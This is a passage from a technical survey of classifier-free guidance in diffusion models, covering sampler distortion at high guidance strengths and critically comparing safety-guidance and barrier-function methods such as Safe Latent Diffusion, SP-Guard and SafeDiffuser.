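This is a tilted distribution that favours a high score log p(z | x), with exponent λ = 1 + w. Since p(z | x) is at most 1, exact tilting multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/Z. One could sample from the target by rejection, drawing images from the base model and keeping each with probability p(z | x)^(1+w), which takes 1/Z tries per accepted image on average.

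### Tilting and adding noise in the wrong order

A diffusion sampler needs the right score at every noise level, and the formula is right only at the last one. To get the correct score, one must tilt the clean distribution first and then add noise, which gives

∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log E[p(z | x₀)^(1+w)],

where E is again the average over the clean images x₀ that x might become. Guidance adds noise first and tilts afterwards, which gives

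∇ log p_t(x) + (1 + w) ∇ log E[p(z | x₀)].

The exponent has moved from inside the average to outside it. In general, the two expressions are equal only when w = 0 or when no noise remains. With no noise, the average covers a single image.

Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a cat, with p(z | x₀) = 1, or a dog, with p(z | x₀) = 0. The average of p(z | x₀)^(1+w) is then 1/2 for every w. At w = 9, guidance instead uses (1/2)^10, or about 0.001, so it pushes far too hard away from images whose class is undecided. Experiments in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) showed the same behaviour in classifier guidance, where larger strengths bent the sampling paths further from the classifier's decision boundary.

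The resulting distribution also depends on the sampler. DDPM adds fresh noise at each backward step and DDIM adds none, but without guidance they produce the same distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves a case where their distributions differ under guidance. The full data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and the data with the chosen label follow one with mean 0 and variance 1. At guidance strength w, the exact target has variance 2/(2 + w), while guided DDPM produces a variance of (2 − 2^(−2w))/(1 + 2w) and guided DDIM produces 2^(−w).

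| w | Exact target | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

According to the paper's text, the DDPM variance is about twice the target's for large w, but the paper's formulas give about half. At w = 9, the spread of the DDIM outputs is a tenth of what it should be. Each output lies near the centre of the data and would look typical on its own, so you would have to compare many samples to notice the lost variety.

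Bradley and Nakkiran also explain that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided DDPM step amounts to a plain DDIM step for images with the prompt, followed by a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics moves a sample slightly along the score of a distribution and adds a little noise, and it would converge to that distribution if repeated for long enough. Here, that distribution is the noised data tilted with strength 2w instead of w. Guidance therefore moves samples toward a tilt twice as strong as the nominal one, but takes only one short step toward it at each noise level. This is why stronger guidance behaves like a stronger tilt even though its samples follow none of the tilted distributions.

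### Two classes that don't overlap

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly that something other than the target distribution can affect guided samples. The data fill two separate squares, one for each class. Every point in the right-hand square has p(z | x) = 1 for the right-hand class, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the exact target is uniform over that square for every w above 0. Guided samples instead crowd toward the edge farthest from the other square, and the crowding grows with w.

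The one-dimensional version of the problem shows how this happens. Guidance adds a push of size

w q (m₊ − m₋) / b²

to the ordinary motion. Here q is the probability that the noisy point came from the wrong class, m₊ and m₋ are the average clean points it would have come from in the right and wrong class, and b² is the variance of the noise. The push stays strong until q has fallen to about 1/w. With a large w, the point shoots past the right class altogether before the push fades. Ordinary denoising then pulls it back, but by the time it reaches the outer edge of the class, the noise is nearly gone and the sampler has little movement left. The point stays near the edge.

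Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for classes that fill the intervals [α₁, α₂] and [−α₂, −α₁]. A guided sample ends within 32α₂/√(ln w) of α₂ with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in w. The theorem requires ln w to exceed 9,000, far beyond any practical strength, though they say they did not try to find the smallest w that works. The evidence for ordinary strengths comes from the simulation, where the crowding was already sharp at w = 3.

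### Two classes that do

With overlapping classes, the exact target does move as w grows, so one can ask whether guidance moves by the right amount. Chidambaram and colleagues take two bell curves of variance 1, centred at +1 and −1, and guide toward the first. Their equation for the deterministic sampler simplifies to

dx/ds = (1 + w) − w tanh(s x),

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean data). At w = 0 the speed is always 1, so each starting point moves up by exactly 1 and the noise becomes the right bell curve. For large w, the speed is as high as 2w + 1 deep on the wrong side, w + 1 when the class is undecided, and close to 1 once the point is clearly in the right class.

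At w = 100 the exact target peaks at about 2.5, a value that about 4% of base-model samples exceed. Solving the equation numerically, starting at 0, gives an endpoint of about 10.2, and only about one base-model sample in 10²⁰ lies that far out.

Rejection sampling, a much cruder method, would reach the target with about 23 base-model draws per sample, and exact tilting cannot make any region more than about 23 times as common as it is under the base model. The importance weights are therefore far from degenerate. Guidance produces off-manifold samples here even though its target is close to the base model and the scores are exact.

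The gap between the guided samples and the target's peak widens with w because the peak grows only logarithmically. By the theorem, almost all guided samples lie beyond a threshold that grows like √w for large w. The paper's introduction gives this threshold as √w, but the full proof establishes √(w + 1)/4. At w = 100, the proved threshold is about 2.5, which is no higher than the target's peak, so the theorem doesn't establish a gap. At w = 10,000, the threshold is about 25 and the peak is about 4.4.

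### Errors in the learned score

In those examples the sampler uses the exact scores. A real network learns them from data, and training weights its errors by how often noisy data fall in each region, so the network can be badly wrong far from the data and still have a tiny average error. Ordinary sampling rarely visits such regions, but strong guidance sends samples through them on their way back to the class.

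Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this can be fatal. However small the permitted average error, and for any w that is large enough, they construct a pair of score estimates within that error that send nearly all guided samples outside the data's support. The classes fill the intervals from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1. Both estimates are exact up to a point R = ln(w)/32, and beyond it both simply return −x. In that outer region the guided motion is

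x − (1 + w)x + wx = 0,

so a point that swings out as far as R freezes there and never returns. The error costs almost nothing on average because noisy data so rarely lie beyond R.

According to the paper's abstract, sufficiently large guidance pushes samples off the support for any nonzero error. The proof shows only that *some* network with that error fails; one whose mistakes happened to point back toward the data would not. The construction also needs R to be at least 2, so w must be at least e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. The result establishes that a network with small training error can still fail under guidance, but it gives little indication of the strength at which a particular image model breaks.

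The experiments cover guidance strengths used in practice, though they rely mostly on visual inspection. With a model of handwritten digits, the paths began to swing out and return at large w, and the images looked best at w = 3, the largest tested value without a swing. With a model of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, no swing appeared even at ω = 25, but the raw pixel values increasingly fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255. The images looked best at ω = 5, the highest strength at which all pixel values stayed within that range. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the swing and the out-of-range pixels as rules of thumb for choosing a strength, and describe the ImageNet test as a minimal demonstration.

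### Why the distortion can vanish in high dimensions

*What does guidance do?* proves its theorems in one dimension, whereas an image has many thousands. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) conclude that guidance correctly samples the distribution of the chosen class when the number of dimensions d is large enough. They assume exact scores and two equally common bell-curve classes centred at m and −m, with the length of m growing in proportion to √d so that the classes stay well apart. They hold w fixed while d goes to infinity. Since p(z | x) is almost always 0 or 1 for classes this far apart, the tilted distribution is nearly the same as the distribution of the chosen class.

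The argument divides sampling into two stages. In the first, noise hides the class, and guidance pushes the sample toward the right one. In the second, every noisy sample clearly belongs to one class. Near such a sample, p_t(x) is that class's density times a constant, so the scores with and without the label are equal and the guidance terms cancel. The details of the output form in this second stage, when guidance has no effect. In simulations with guidance strength w = 15, guided samples overshot the class and clustered too tightly in dimension d = 2. Both errors had practically disappeared at d = 200. For large but finite d, the theory gives a relative overshoot of order 1/√d.

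The theorems are compatible because one set fixes the dimension and lets w grow, while the other fixes w and lets the dimension grow. The choice of sampler also matters. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues analyse a sampler that adds fresh noise, and once guidance has faded, each step shrinks the displacement that early guidance caused. The deterministic sampler has no such correction. For classes of variance 1 with centres at distance √d from the origin, its motion along the line between the centres follows the equation given earlier, except that s runs to √d instead of 1. By s = 1, guidance at w = 100 has faded, and from then on the guided and unguided paths move at the same speed. A path that starts at 0 therefore ends about 9.2 standard deviations beyond its unguided endpoint, whether d is 1 or a million. As d grows, this error shrinks toward zero relative to the distance between the classes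 but stays the same relative to the width of the class in that direction.

Real prompts also fit the assumptions only loosely. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues measured the gap between the two scores in four image models and found that it rises and then falls during sampling, as their theory predicts. But many concepts in prompts and safety rules are matters of degree, and whether a noisy image will fit them may not be settled until late in sampling. If guidance did not affect the second stage, changing its strength should have little effect on finished images.

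### What happens to image quality as strength rises

It has a considerable effect. Chung and colleagues generated 10,000 images from the captions of COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, using the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 DDIM steps. *Classifier-free Guidance with Adaptive Scaling* (Malarz, Kasymov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test at the same strengths. Both tests compared ordinary guidance (CFG) with CFG++, Chung and colleagues' modified version. The table gives the FID, where lower is better.

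| ω | CFG, Chung and colleagues | CFG++, Chung and colleagues | CFG, Malarz and colleagues | CFG++, Malarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 13.94 | 13.36 |
| 5 | 15.08 | 14.95 | 16.16 | 16.02 |
| 7.5 | 17.71 | 17.47 | 18.98 | 18.57 |
| 9 | 20.01 | 19.34 | 20.16 | 20.48 |
| 12.5 | 21.23 | 20.88 | 22.32 | 21.97 |

*Generative Models* (2026) repeats the textbook account that guidance trades diversity for a closer match to the prompt. At high strength, this trade gets steadily worse. Both papers also report the CLIP score, which uses a separate network to measure how well an image matches its caption. In Chung and colleagues' test, the score for ordinary guidance rose from 0.298 to 0.310 as ω increased from 2 to 5. Increasing ω further to 12.5 raised the score only to 0.313, while the FID rose by another 6 points.

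Part of the rise would occur even with a perfect sampler, because the reference set consists of ordinary photographs rather than samples from the tilted distribution. Neither paper measures how large that part is.

### CFG++ and limited intervals

The best-known fixes change how guidance steers the sample, and their developers judge them by image quality. Recovering the tilted distribution itself requires reweighting samples during generation.

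A DDIM step first estimates the finished image, then adds noise back to reach the next, lower noise level. Ordinary guidance uses the guided score for both parts, while CFG++ uses it only for the estimate and adds the noise back using the score without the prompt. CFG++ also replaces ω with a setting λ between 0 and 1. Chung and colleagues argue that ordinary guidance extrapolates beyond the estimates with and without the prompt and so leaves the manifold of realistic images, whereas CFG++ stays between the two estimates.

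CFG++ improves FID only slightly over ordinary guidance. In Chung and colleagues' own test, the gain was 1.09 points at ω = 2 and between 0.13 and 0.67 at the higher strengths. Malarz and colleagues found gains of 0.14 to 0.58 at four of the five strengths and a slight loss at ω = 9. The geometric argument for CFG++ is also weaker than it looks because, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, the method is equivalent to ordinary guidance with a particular schedule of strengths. By their formula, the equivalent ω at λ = 1 is above 1 at every step, so each step still extrapolates. Their comparisons show clearer benefits in other tasks, such as recovering the noise that would regenerate a given photograph.

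Kynkäänniemi and colleagues change only when guidance is applied during sampling. In a one-dimensional example with exact scores, guidance at ω = 6 pushed paths far outside the distribution early in sampling and almost entirely lost one of the class's two peaks. Switching guidance off at high noise levels restored the peak, while switching it off at low noise levels made little difference. They therefore apply guidance only in the middle of sampling.

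On ImageNet, with the best settings for each method, limiting guidance to the middle steps reduced the FID of EDM2-XXL, a large model, from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance active in 6 of the 32 steps. FID fell from 2.23 to 1.68 for a smaller version and from 3.04 to 2.40 for DiT-XL/2, which has a different architecture. Most of the improvement came from greater variety. The best guidance strength ω for EDM2-XXL also rose from 1.2 to 2.0, because the harm from early guidance no longer outweighed the benefit in the middle. Both strengths are far below those common in text-to-image models.

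The gain may not carry over to text prompts. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues tested the limited interval on five models. They also tested their own variant, power-law guidance, which adjusts the guidance strength based on the gap between the two scores.

| Model and test data | Ordinary guidance | Limited interval | Power-law guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, ImageNet | 2.24 | 1.97 | 2.09 |
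| EDM2-S, ImageNet | 2.23 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| MMDiT, web captions | 8.6 | 8.58 | 8.3 |
| MDTv2, web captions | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| MMDiT (flow matching), COCO | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Limiting guidance to part of the sampling process gave the lowest FID on both ImageNet models, but it did no better than ordinary guidance on web captions. For MDTv2, applying guidance throughout sampling worked better than any limited interval.

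Malarz and colleagues vary the guidance strength along a smooth curve that starts and ends at zero, and also normalise the size of the guidance term. In their test on COCO captions, this gave an FID of 20.97 at ω = 12.5, against 22.32 for ordinary guidance. At ω = 2 it did worse than ordinary guidance, with 15.02 against 13.94.

### Rotation instead of extrapolation

At high strengths, guided images often have garish, oversaturated colours. Models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the image, a list of numbers called a latent vector. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trace the oversaturation to this vector's magnitude. They found that stronger guidance increases the magnitude, and that vectors with larger magnitudes decode into more saturated images.

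A version of the overshoot result has been proved for any number of bell-curve classes in any number of dimensions. It applies to surface classes, which lie on the outside of the data cloud. From the same starting noise, guidance carries a sample from one of these classes further outward than ordinary sampling does. When there are only two classes, both are surface classes, which is one reason the one-dimensional examples look so bad.

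Angle Domain Guidance (ADG), a proposed remedy, measures the angle between the estimated images with and without the prompt. It then rotates the estimate with the prompt further away from the one without it, by ω − 1 times that angle, up to a maximum of 60 degrees. The resulting vector is at most √2 times as long as the original estimate.

Jin and colleagues tested it with Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 10,000 COCO captions, using 10 sampling steps. They also tested APG, an earlier method for preventing oversaturation. Besides FID, the table gives ImageReward, a score from a network trained on human preferences. Higher ImageReward is better.

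| ω | CFG: FID | ADG: FID | APG: FID | CFG: ImageReward | ADG: ImageReward | APG: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 16.4 | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 16.1 | −0.66 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Ordinary guidance has almost the same FID at ω = 10 as at ω = 2, but its ImageReward falls from 0.71 to −0.14, so a developer who watched only the FID would have missed most of the damage. APG has the lowest FID at the highest strength, while ADG keeps the better ImageReward. CFG++ did worse than ordinary guidance from ω = 4 upward and reached an FID of 22.6 at ω = 15. Jin and colleagues report that the best setting for CFG++ depends heavily on the number of steps, and they used only 10 steps, compared with 50 in the tests on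 Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Much of ADG's stability comes from its 60-degree limit on rotation. When Jin and colleagues removed the limit at ω = 8, the FID rose from 16.7 to 28.6 and ImageReward fell from 0.97 to −0.78. Once the rotation reaches the limit, raising ω no longer rotates the estimate, so guidance at ω = 15 can be much weaker in ADG than in ordinary guidance. Even so, the images match their prompts just as well. ADG's CLIP score rises from 0.315 at ω = 2 to 0.324 at ω = 15, while ordinary guidance's score falls from 0.316 to 0.290. But ADG has no formal guarantee, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and its derivation does not link its outputs to the tilted distribution.

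## Safe Latent Diffusion and later safety guidance for image generators

Negative prompting is the simplest way to turn classifier-free guidance into a safety measure. The sampler swaps the score without a prompt for the score given an unwanted concept u, so each step moves toward the prompt z and away from u. On clean images this gives the score of a distribution proportional to

p(x) p(z | x)^ω / p(u | x)^(ω−1).

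The exact target for the prompt multiplies the probability of each image by 1 − p(u | x), which is never more than 1. The negative prompt instead divides by a power of p(u | x), so its factor has no upper limit. If one harmless image has a 1% chance of showing the concept and another has a 0.01% chance, the exact target scales their probabilities almost equally, but at ω = 7.5 the negative prompt favours the second by a factor of 10¹³. Guidance therefore continues to steer the sampler away from the concept well after the image is safe.

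### A third noise prediction

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which first appeared in 2022, tries to push only where it is needed. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built it for Stable Diffusion, which at each step predicts the noise to remove from a latent vector. (The predicted noise is the score with its sign reversed and rescaled.) To the usual predictions with the prompt, ε_z, and without it, ε₀, SLD adds a third, ε_u, for a list of 20 terms such as "violence", "nudity" and "drug use". It follows

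ε₀ + ω(ε_z − ε₀ − γ), with γ = μ(ε_u − ε₀).

The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the latent vector. It depends on φ = s(ε_z − ε_u), with s between 200 and 5,000, where ε_z − ε_u is below a threshold, and is zero elsewhere.

The paper's formula for μ, max(1, |φ|), is almost certainly a misprint for min(1, |φ|). The printed version appears in both the equation and the pseudo-code and has no upper limit. But Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor and that a larger s only sets more values to 1, which fits min. With s = 1,000 and a difference of 0.1, max gives 100 and min gives 1. Yu and Moon (2025) print the formula with min in *SP-Guard*, and *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes SLD's scale as always smaller than the ordinary guidance scale.

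With clipping, μ is close to an on-off switch, because at s = 1,000 any difference larger than 0.001 gives the full value of 1. The threshold applies to the signed difference, so a large negative difference passes. If negative differences are as common as positive ones, about half of the latent values are pushed even at a threshold of zero, however harmless the prompt. At the strongest setting the threshold is 1 and nearly every value should pass, so the formula becomes ε₀ + ω(ε_z − ε_u). This differs from negative prompting only in its first term, which is ε₀ instead of ε_u. That explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that their strongest setting often behaves like a negative prompt.

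Two more settings control the timing. A warm-up period applies no correction during the first few of roughly 50 steps so that the composition can form. Momentum adds a fraction of a running average of past corrections to each new one, which helps to remove large unsafe areas. If the new correction is the same at every step, a momentum of 0.5 eventually doubles the total, which can then exceed the clipped value.

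### The test on 4,703 prompts

Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts by searching a public gallery for terms related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. An automatic tool rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images for each prompt, and an image counted as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The FID column comes from a separate test on COCO captions, and the last column comes from raters who compared guided and unguided images for another set of ordinary prompts.

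| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold | Momentum | Flagged | FID | Rated equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 | – |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% |

A plain negative prompt reduced the flagged share to 18%. Only the two strongest SLD settings did better, though Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompting works less well than SLD.

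They also say that raters slightly preferred the guided images. The percentages don't establish this, because they count ties together with votes for the guided images. If a quarter of the answers were ties and the rest split evenly, the figure would be 62.5%.

Low rates of flagged images are hard to interpret because the classifiers also flag harmless ones. Schramowski and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate at roughly 9%, the same as the share of images flagged at the maximum setting, but this estimate appears to assume that most of the images still flagged at that setting are harmless. If the estimate is right and the classifiers miss nothing, about a third of the original images were truly inappropriate and the maximum setting removed nearly all of them.

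The failures also cluster on particular prompts. For a user who tries 25 prompts, the expected share of flagged images on the worst one fell only from 96% to 60%. If a 9% flag rate were spread evenly over all prompts, that share would be about 30%. Some of the clustering may come from prompts for which the classifier tends to flag harmless images.

FID rose by 4.3 points on captions that mostly describe everyday scenes. For such captions, P(S) is close to 1 and the exact target is almost the same as the base model, so nearly all of this change is sampler error. Schramowski and colleagues did not measure FID on the 4,703 prompts, where the guidance acts most strongly. Editing the model's weights can also damage the images produced for harmless requests. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model edited to remove its concept of violence drew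 "a chef slicing a piece of meat" without the knife or the meat.

Comparing SLD fairly with rejection sampling would have taken little computation. On a prompt where 39% of images are inappropriate, rejection sampling needs an average of only 1.6 tries per acceptable image, and the importance weights are far from degenerate. SLD also adds computation, since it runs the network a third time at every step. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed it at 22.7 seconds for four images, against 15.8 for the unguided model, or 1.4 times as long. A filter therefore takes about the same computation as SLD on such a prompt. Guidance has a stronger case on prompts where almost every image is unsafe.

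### How hard to push

The correct strength follows from a short calculation. Suppose that under the base model a noisy image has probability q of becoming an unsafe image. The average of all the clean images it might become is then a mixture,

E_all = (1 − q) E_safe + q E_unsafe,

and solving for the safe average gives

E_safe = E_all + (q / (1 − q)) (E_all − E_unsafe).

A diffusion step needs only this average to compute the score, so the formula gives an exact method for safe sampling. It moves the estimate away from the unsafe average with a strength equal to the odds that the image will be unsafe. That strength is 0.01 when q is 1%, 1 when q is 50%, and 99 when q is 99%. Any constant strength is therefore too high for harmless images and too low for those most likely to be unsafe. *SafeCFG* (2024) describes the first of these problems in ordinary negative guidance, which degrades clean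 images because it treats all concepts alike.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, base their Safe Denoiser on this relationship. They use a collection of unsafe examples, called the negation set, to define what the sampler should avoid. The method targets the exact safe distribution, which *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) writes as the data distribution restricted to its safe part. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) explains that computing the odds exactly would mean comparing the noisy sample with all the safe data, which is most of the training set, at every step. A practical sampler has to approximate the odds, so it is no longer guaranteed to sample exactly from the target. The Safe Denoiser paper's abstract reports state-of-the-art safety on CoPro, a large set of prompts in seven unsafe categories.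 *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) follows the same principle, with a push that grows with the local ratio of unwanted to wanted density.

SP-Guard estimates the danger from the model's own predictions. During the first 10 of 50 steps, it measures the cosine similarity between the direction the prompt pulls the image and the direction of each unsafe concept. The highest average becomes the prompt's risk score, which scales the later push. The push applies only to the 10% of latent values that the unsafe concept affects most, and it weakens toward the end of sampling. The risk score is at best a rough approximation of the correct odds, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and the odds have no upper limit.

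Yu and Moon compared it with SLD on the same set of inappropriate prompts. Their unsafe rate is an average over four classifiers, which is partly why the unguided figure is 25% instead of 39%. LPIPS measures how different an image looks from the one the unguided model makes from the same starting noise.

| Method | Unsafe | LPIPS | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25.2% | – | 19.36 |
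| Negative prompt | 14.7% | 0.45 | 24.69 |
| SLD, weak | 19.5% | 0.17 | 20.65 |
| SLD, medium | 15.3% | 0.34 | 22.51 |
| SLD, strong | 11.6% | 0.45 | 25.83 |
| SLD, maximum | 10.0% | 0.56 | 33.85 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 0.39 | 20.78 |

SP-Guard is about as safe as SLD's strong setting but raises FID by only 1.4 points instead of 6.5, as expected of a method that mostly leaves harmless prompts alone. SLD's maximum setting still had a lower unsafe rate than SP-Guard on three of the four sets of risky prompts that Yu and Moon tested. It also raised FID by 14.5 points in their tests, compared with 4.3 in the original SLD paper, although both used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Because this gap is so large, comparing FIDs across papers is unwise.

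### When to push

SLD's warm-up preserves the composition by applying no safety guidance in the early steps. Kim, Kim and Park (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Safety-Guided Flow*. They connect negative guidance with control barrier functions, which robot planners use to avoid obstacles, and identify a critical window early in sampling when guidance must be strong, after which it should decay to zero. Yet early guidance also reduced variety the most in the limited-interval experiments of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. Because the early steps settle what the image will show, guiding them is the easiest way to avoid an unsafe scene, but it is also most likely to exclude legitimate ones.

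Such schedules are hard to apply to generators that use only a few sampling steps. Safety-Guided Flow originally acted in the first 20% of sampling, and *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that this window contains no steps when a model uses only four. Guo and Du (2026) also find in *VSF* that conventional guidance often fails to remove negative-prompt concepts in few-step models.

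*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds to an existing safeguard, either SLD or SAFREE. SAFREE filters unsafe meanings out of the prompt's numerical representation. At each step, the algorithm compares possible corrections with the directions of the unsafe content and of the harmless part of the prompt. It then applies a correction in full, removes some of the correction's overlap with the prompt before applying it, or adds nothing. The extra correction fades during the last 28% of steps.

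The main test used 1,000 prompts designed to produce nudity without explicit wording. Five doctoral students also labelled the images from four of the methods without knowing which method had made them. FID and CLIP score were computed on images generated from ordinary captions.

| Method | Unsafe, by classifier | Unsafe, by people | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 96.2% | – | 25.04 | 31.38 |
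| SLD | 88.1% | – | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 29.7% | 44.1% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 16.9% | 15.3% | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 60.1% | – | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 42.3% | 47.9% | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 16.7% | 13.1% | 20.95 | 30.36 |

Training-free guidance lowers the success rate of hostile prompts but does not reliably stop them.

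The human labels support the ranking, but they also show that a classifier's estimates can be far off. The classifier understated the unsafe rate of SLD with Safety-Guided Flow by 14 points. On CoPro, it overstated the benefit of adding Decoupled Safety Control to SAFREE. The unsafe rate fell by 42% according to the classifier (from 15.3% to 8.8%), but by only 18% according to people (from 13.0% to 10.7%).

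The drop in FID from the base model's 25.04 to 20.95 is better read as a sign that the outputs changed than as an improvement. A sampler that followed the exact target would score close to 25 on ordinary captions, and a lower FID only means that the images moved closer to the reference photographs. LPIPS between paired images would have measured how far the outputs moved.

### Scores that rank correctly but are not probabilities

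Na and colleagues also test safe data guidance, a form of classifier guidance that uses a safety score. To get the exact target, the score must be proportional to the probability that an image is safe, so a score that only ranks images correctly is not enough.

Suppose one image has a 90% chance of being safe and another has a 30% chance. The exact target multiplies their base probabilities by weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Raising both safety scores to the fifth power keeps their order but changes the ratio to 243 to 1. The sampler then concentrates on the images that the classifier scores highest, as it would with stronger guidance. Filtering at a fixed cut-off and best-of-n avoid this problem because they depend only on the order.

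Na and colleagues demonstrate the effect in two dimensions. The base model is a bell curve centred at (1, 0), and the probability that a point is safe is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is its distance from (1, 2). The exact target is a narrower bell curve centred at (1, 1). They then replace the safety function with exp(−d⁴/2), which keeps every point in the same order of safety. At the centre of the base model, where d = 2, the gradient of its logarithm is 16 instead of 2. With this change, samples from safe data guidance are further from the exact target in KL divergence. Even a perfect sampler would miss the exact target, because the new safety function moves the peak of the distribution being sampled to about (1, 1.16).

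Most available scores only rank images. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (Becker, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes PickScore as trained on pairs of images to give the higher score to the one people preferred. That training doesn't ensure that a score twice as high means twice the probability of anything. Na and colleagues' safety functions aren't probabilities either. One is the negated sum of a nudity detector's confidence scores, and the other is the negated CLIP similarity to a description of violence. A developer could calibrate such a score by having people label a sample of images and measuring how often the images at each score are safe.

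Na and colleagues' alternative, Safe Text Embedding Guidance, adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the image. At each step it predicts the finished image, scores its safety, and moves the representation in the direction that raises the score. The base model then takes an ordinary step using the altered representation. In the two-dimensional test, this method was less sensitive to the shape of the safety function.

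On 95 hostile prompts for nudity, the method raised the share of safe images from 8% to 79% with one setting and 88% with another, while SLD reached 76%. Similarity to the original images, measured as 1 − LPIPS, was 0.90 and 0.84 respectively, against 0.65 for SLD. On ordinary captions, the method's FID was 22.00, compared with 23.22 for the base model, 24.32 for SLD and 26.90 for safe data guidance. The nudity results are biased in the method's favor because the same detector guided the sampling and judged the images. The violence test used a separate judge, GPT-4o. In that test, the share of safe images from the larger model SDXL rose from 4% to 77% with a similarity of 0.80, while FLUX reached 70% with a similarity of 0.60.

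Na and colleagues argue that their method preserves the base distribution because each step follows the model's own score for some prompt. Their theorem shows that a small change to the prompt acts like a safety term added to the original score. That term comes from the gradient of the safety function and the model's likelihood, not from the true probability of safety, so the sampler targets a different distribution from the exact one. The theorem also omits terms of order ρ², where ρ is the guidance strength, and doesn't bound their size at the strengths used in the experiments.

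## Hard safety constraints in diffusion models for planning and images

Soft guidance makes unsafe outputs less likely, but a robot may need a plan that never crosses an obstacle. A diffusion planner learns from recorded routes to generate a plan as a whole sequence of positions for a controller to follow. If someone adds an obstacle, the plan has to avoid it even though the training routes did not. Control barrier functions are a standard tool in control theory for hard constraints like this, and they can also correct a sampler while it removes noise.

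### Barriers and local traps in SafeDiffuser

A barrier function h is a smooth function that is zero or positive at safe points and negative at unsafe ones. For a round obstacle, h could be the distance from its centre minus its radius. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, treat denoising as motion and apply the barrier to that motion. If u is the velocity of a sample x during denoising, the simplest form of their condition is

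∇h(x) · u + α h(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive number that limits how fast h may fall. The first term is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the safe set, αh is large and x can move almost freely. At the boundary h is zero, so x may not move any further toward danger. Outside the safe set αh is negative, and x has to move back.

SafeDiffuser first takes an ordinary denoising step. It then looks for the velocity closest to the model's own that satisfies the condition at every position in the plan, and moves the plan at that velocity instead.

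Noisy plans usually start with some positions inside an obstacle. In continuous time, the condition above only guarantees that such a violation shrinks to at most e^(−αt) of its initial size by time t, so it may not reach zero. The remaining violation was negligible in the maze tests, where the worst barrier values were around −10⁻⁷. Xiao and colleagues attribute these values to numerical error or to the gaps between steps.

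Local traps are a more serious problem. Once a position is safe, it can never cross an obstacle, even while the plan is still mostly noise. If neighbouring positions start on opposite sides of an obstacle, the plan may get stuck with the obstacle between them. Xiao and colleagues propose two variants to avoid this. The relaxed version allows violations but penalizes them, and gradually stops allowing them. The time-varying version starts with a lower safety threshold and raises it to the real one by the end.

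The three versions scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on the maze task, compared with 1.02 for the unguided planner, and each denoising step took about 15 times as long. But in a robot-arm task, the original version raised the reward from 0.65 to 0.93, possibly because respecting the joint limits also prevented collisions.

### A tube that closes around the safe set

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, develop an idea close to the time-varying version and prove safety for a sampler that takes finite, noisy steps. Number the steps from K down to 0, so that x_K is pure noise and x₀ is the output. The method adds an allowance ε_k to the barrier,

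h̃_k = h(x_k) + ε_k,

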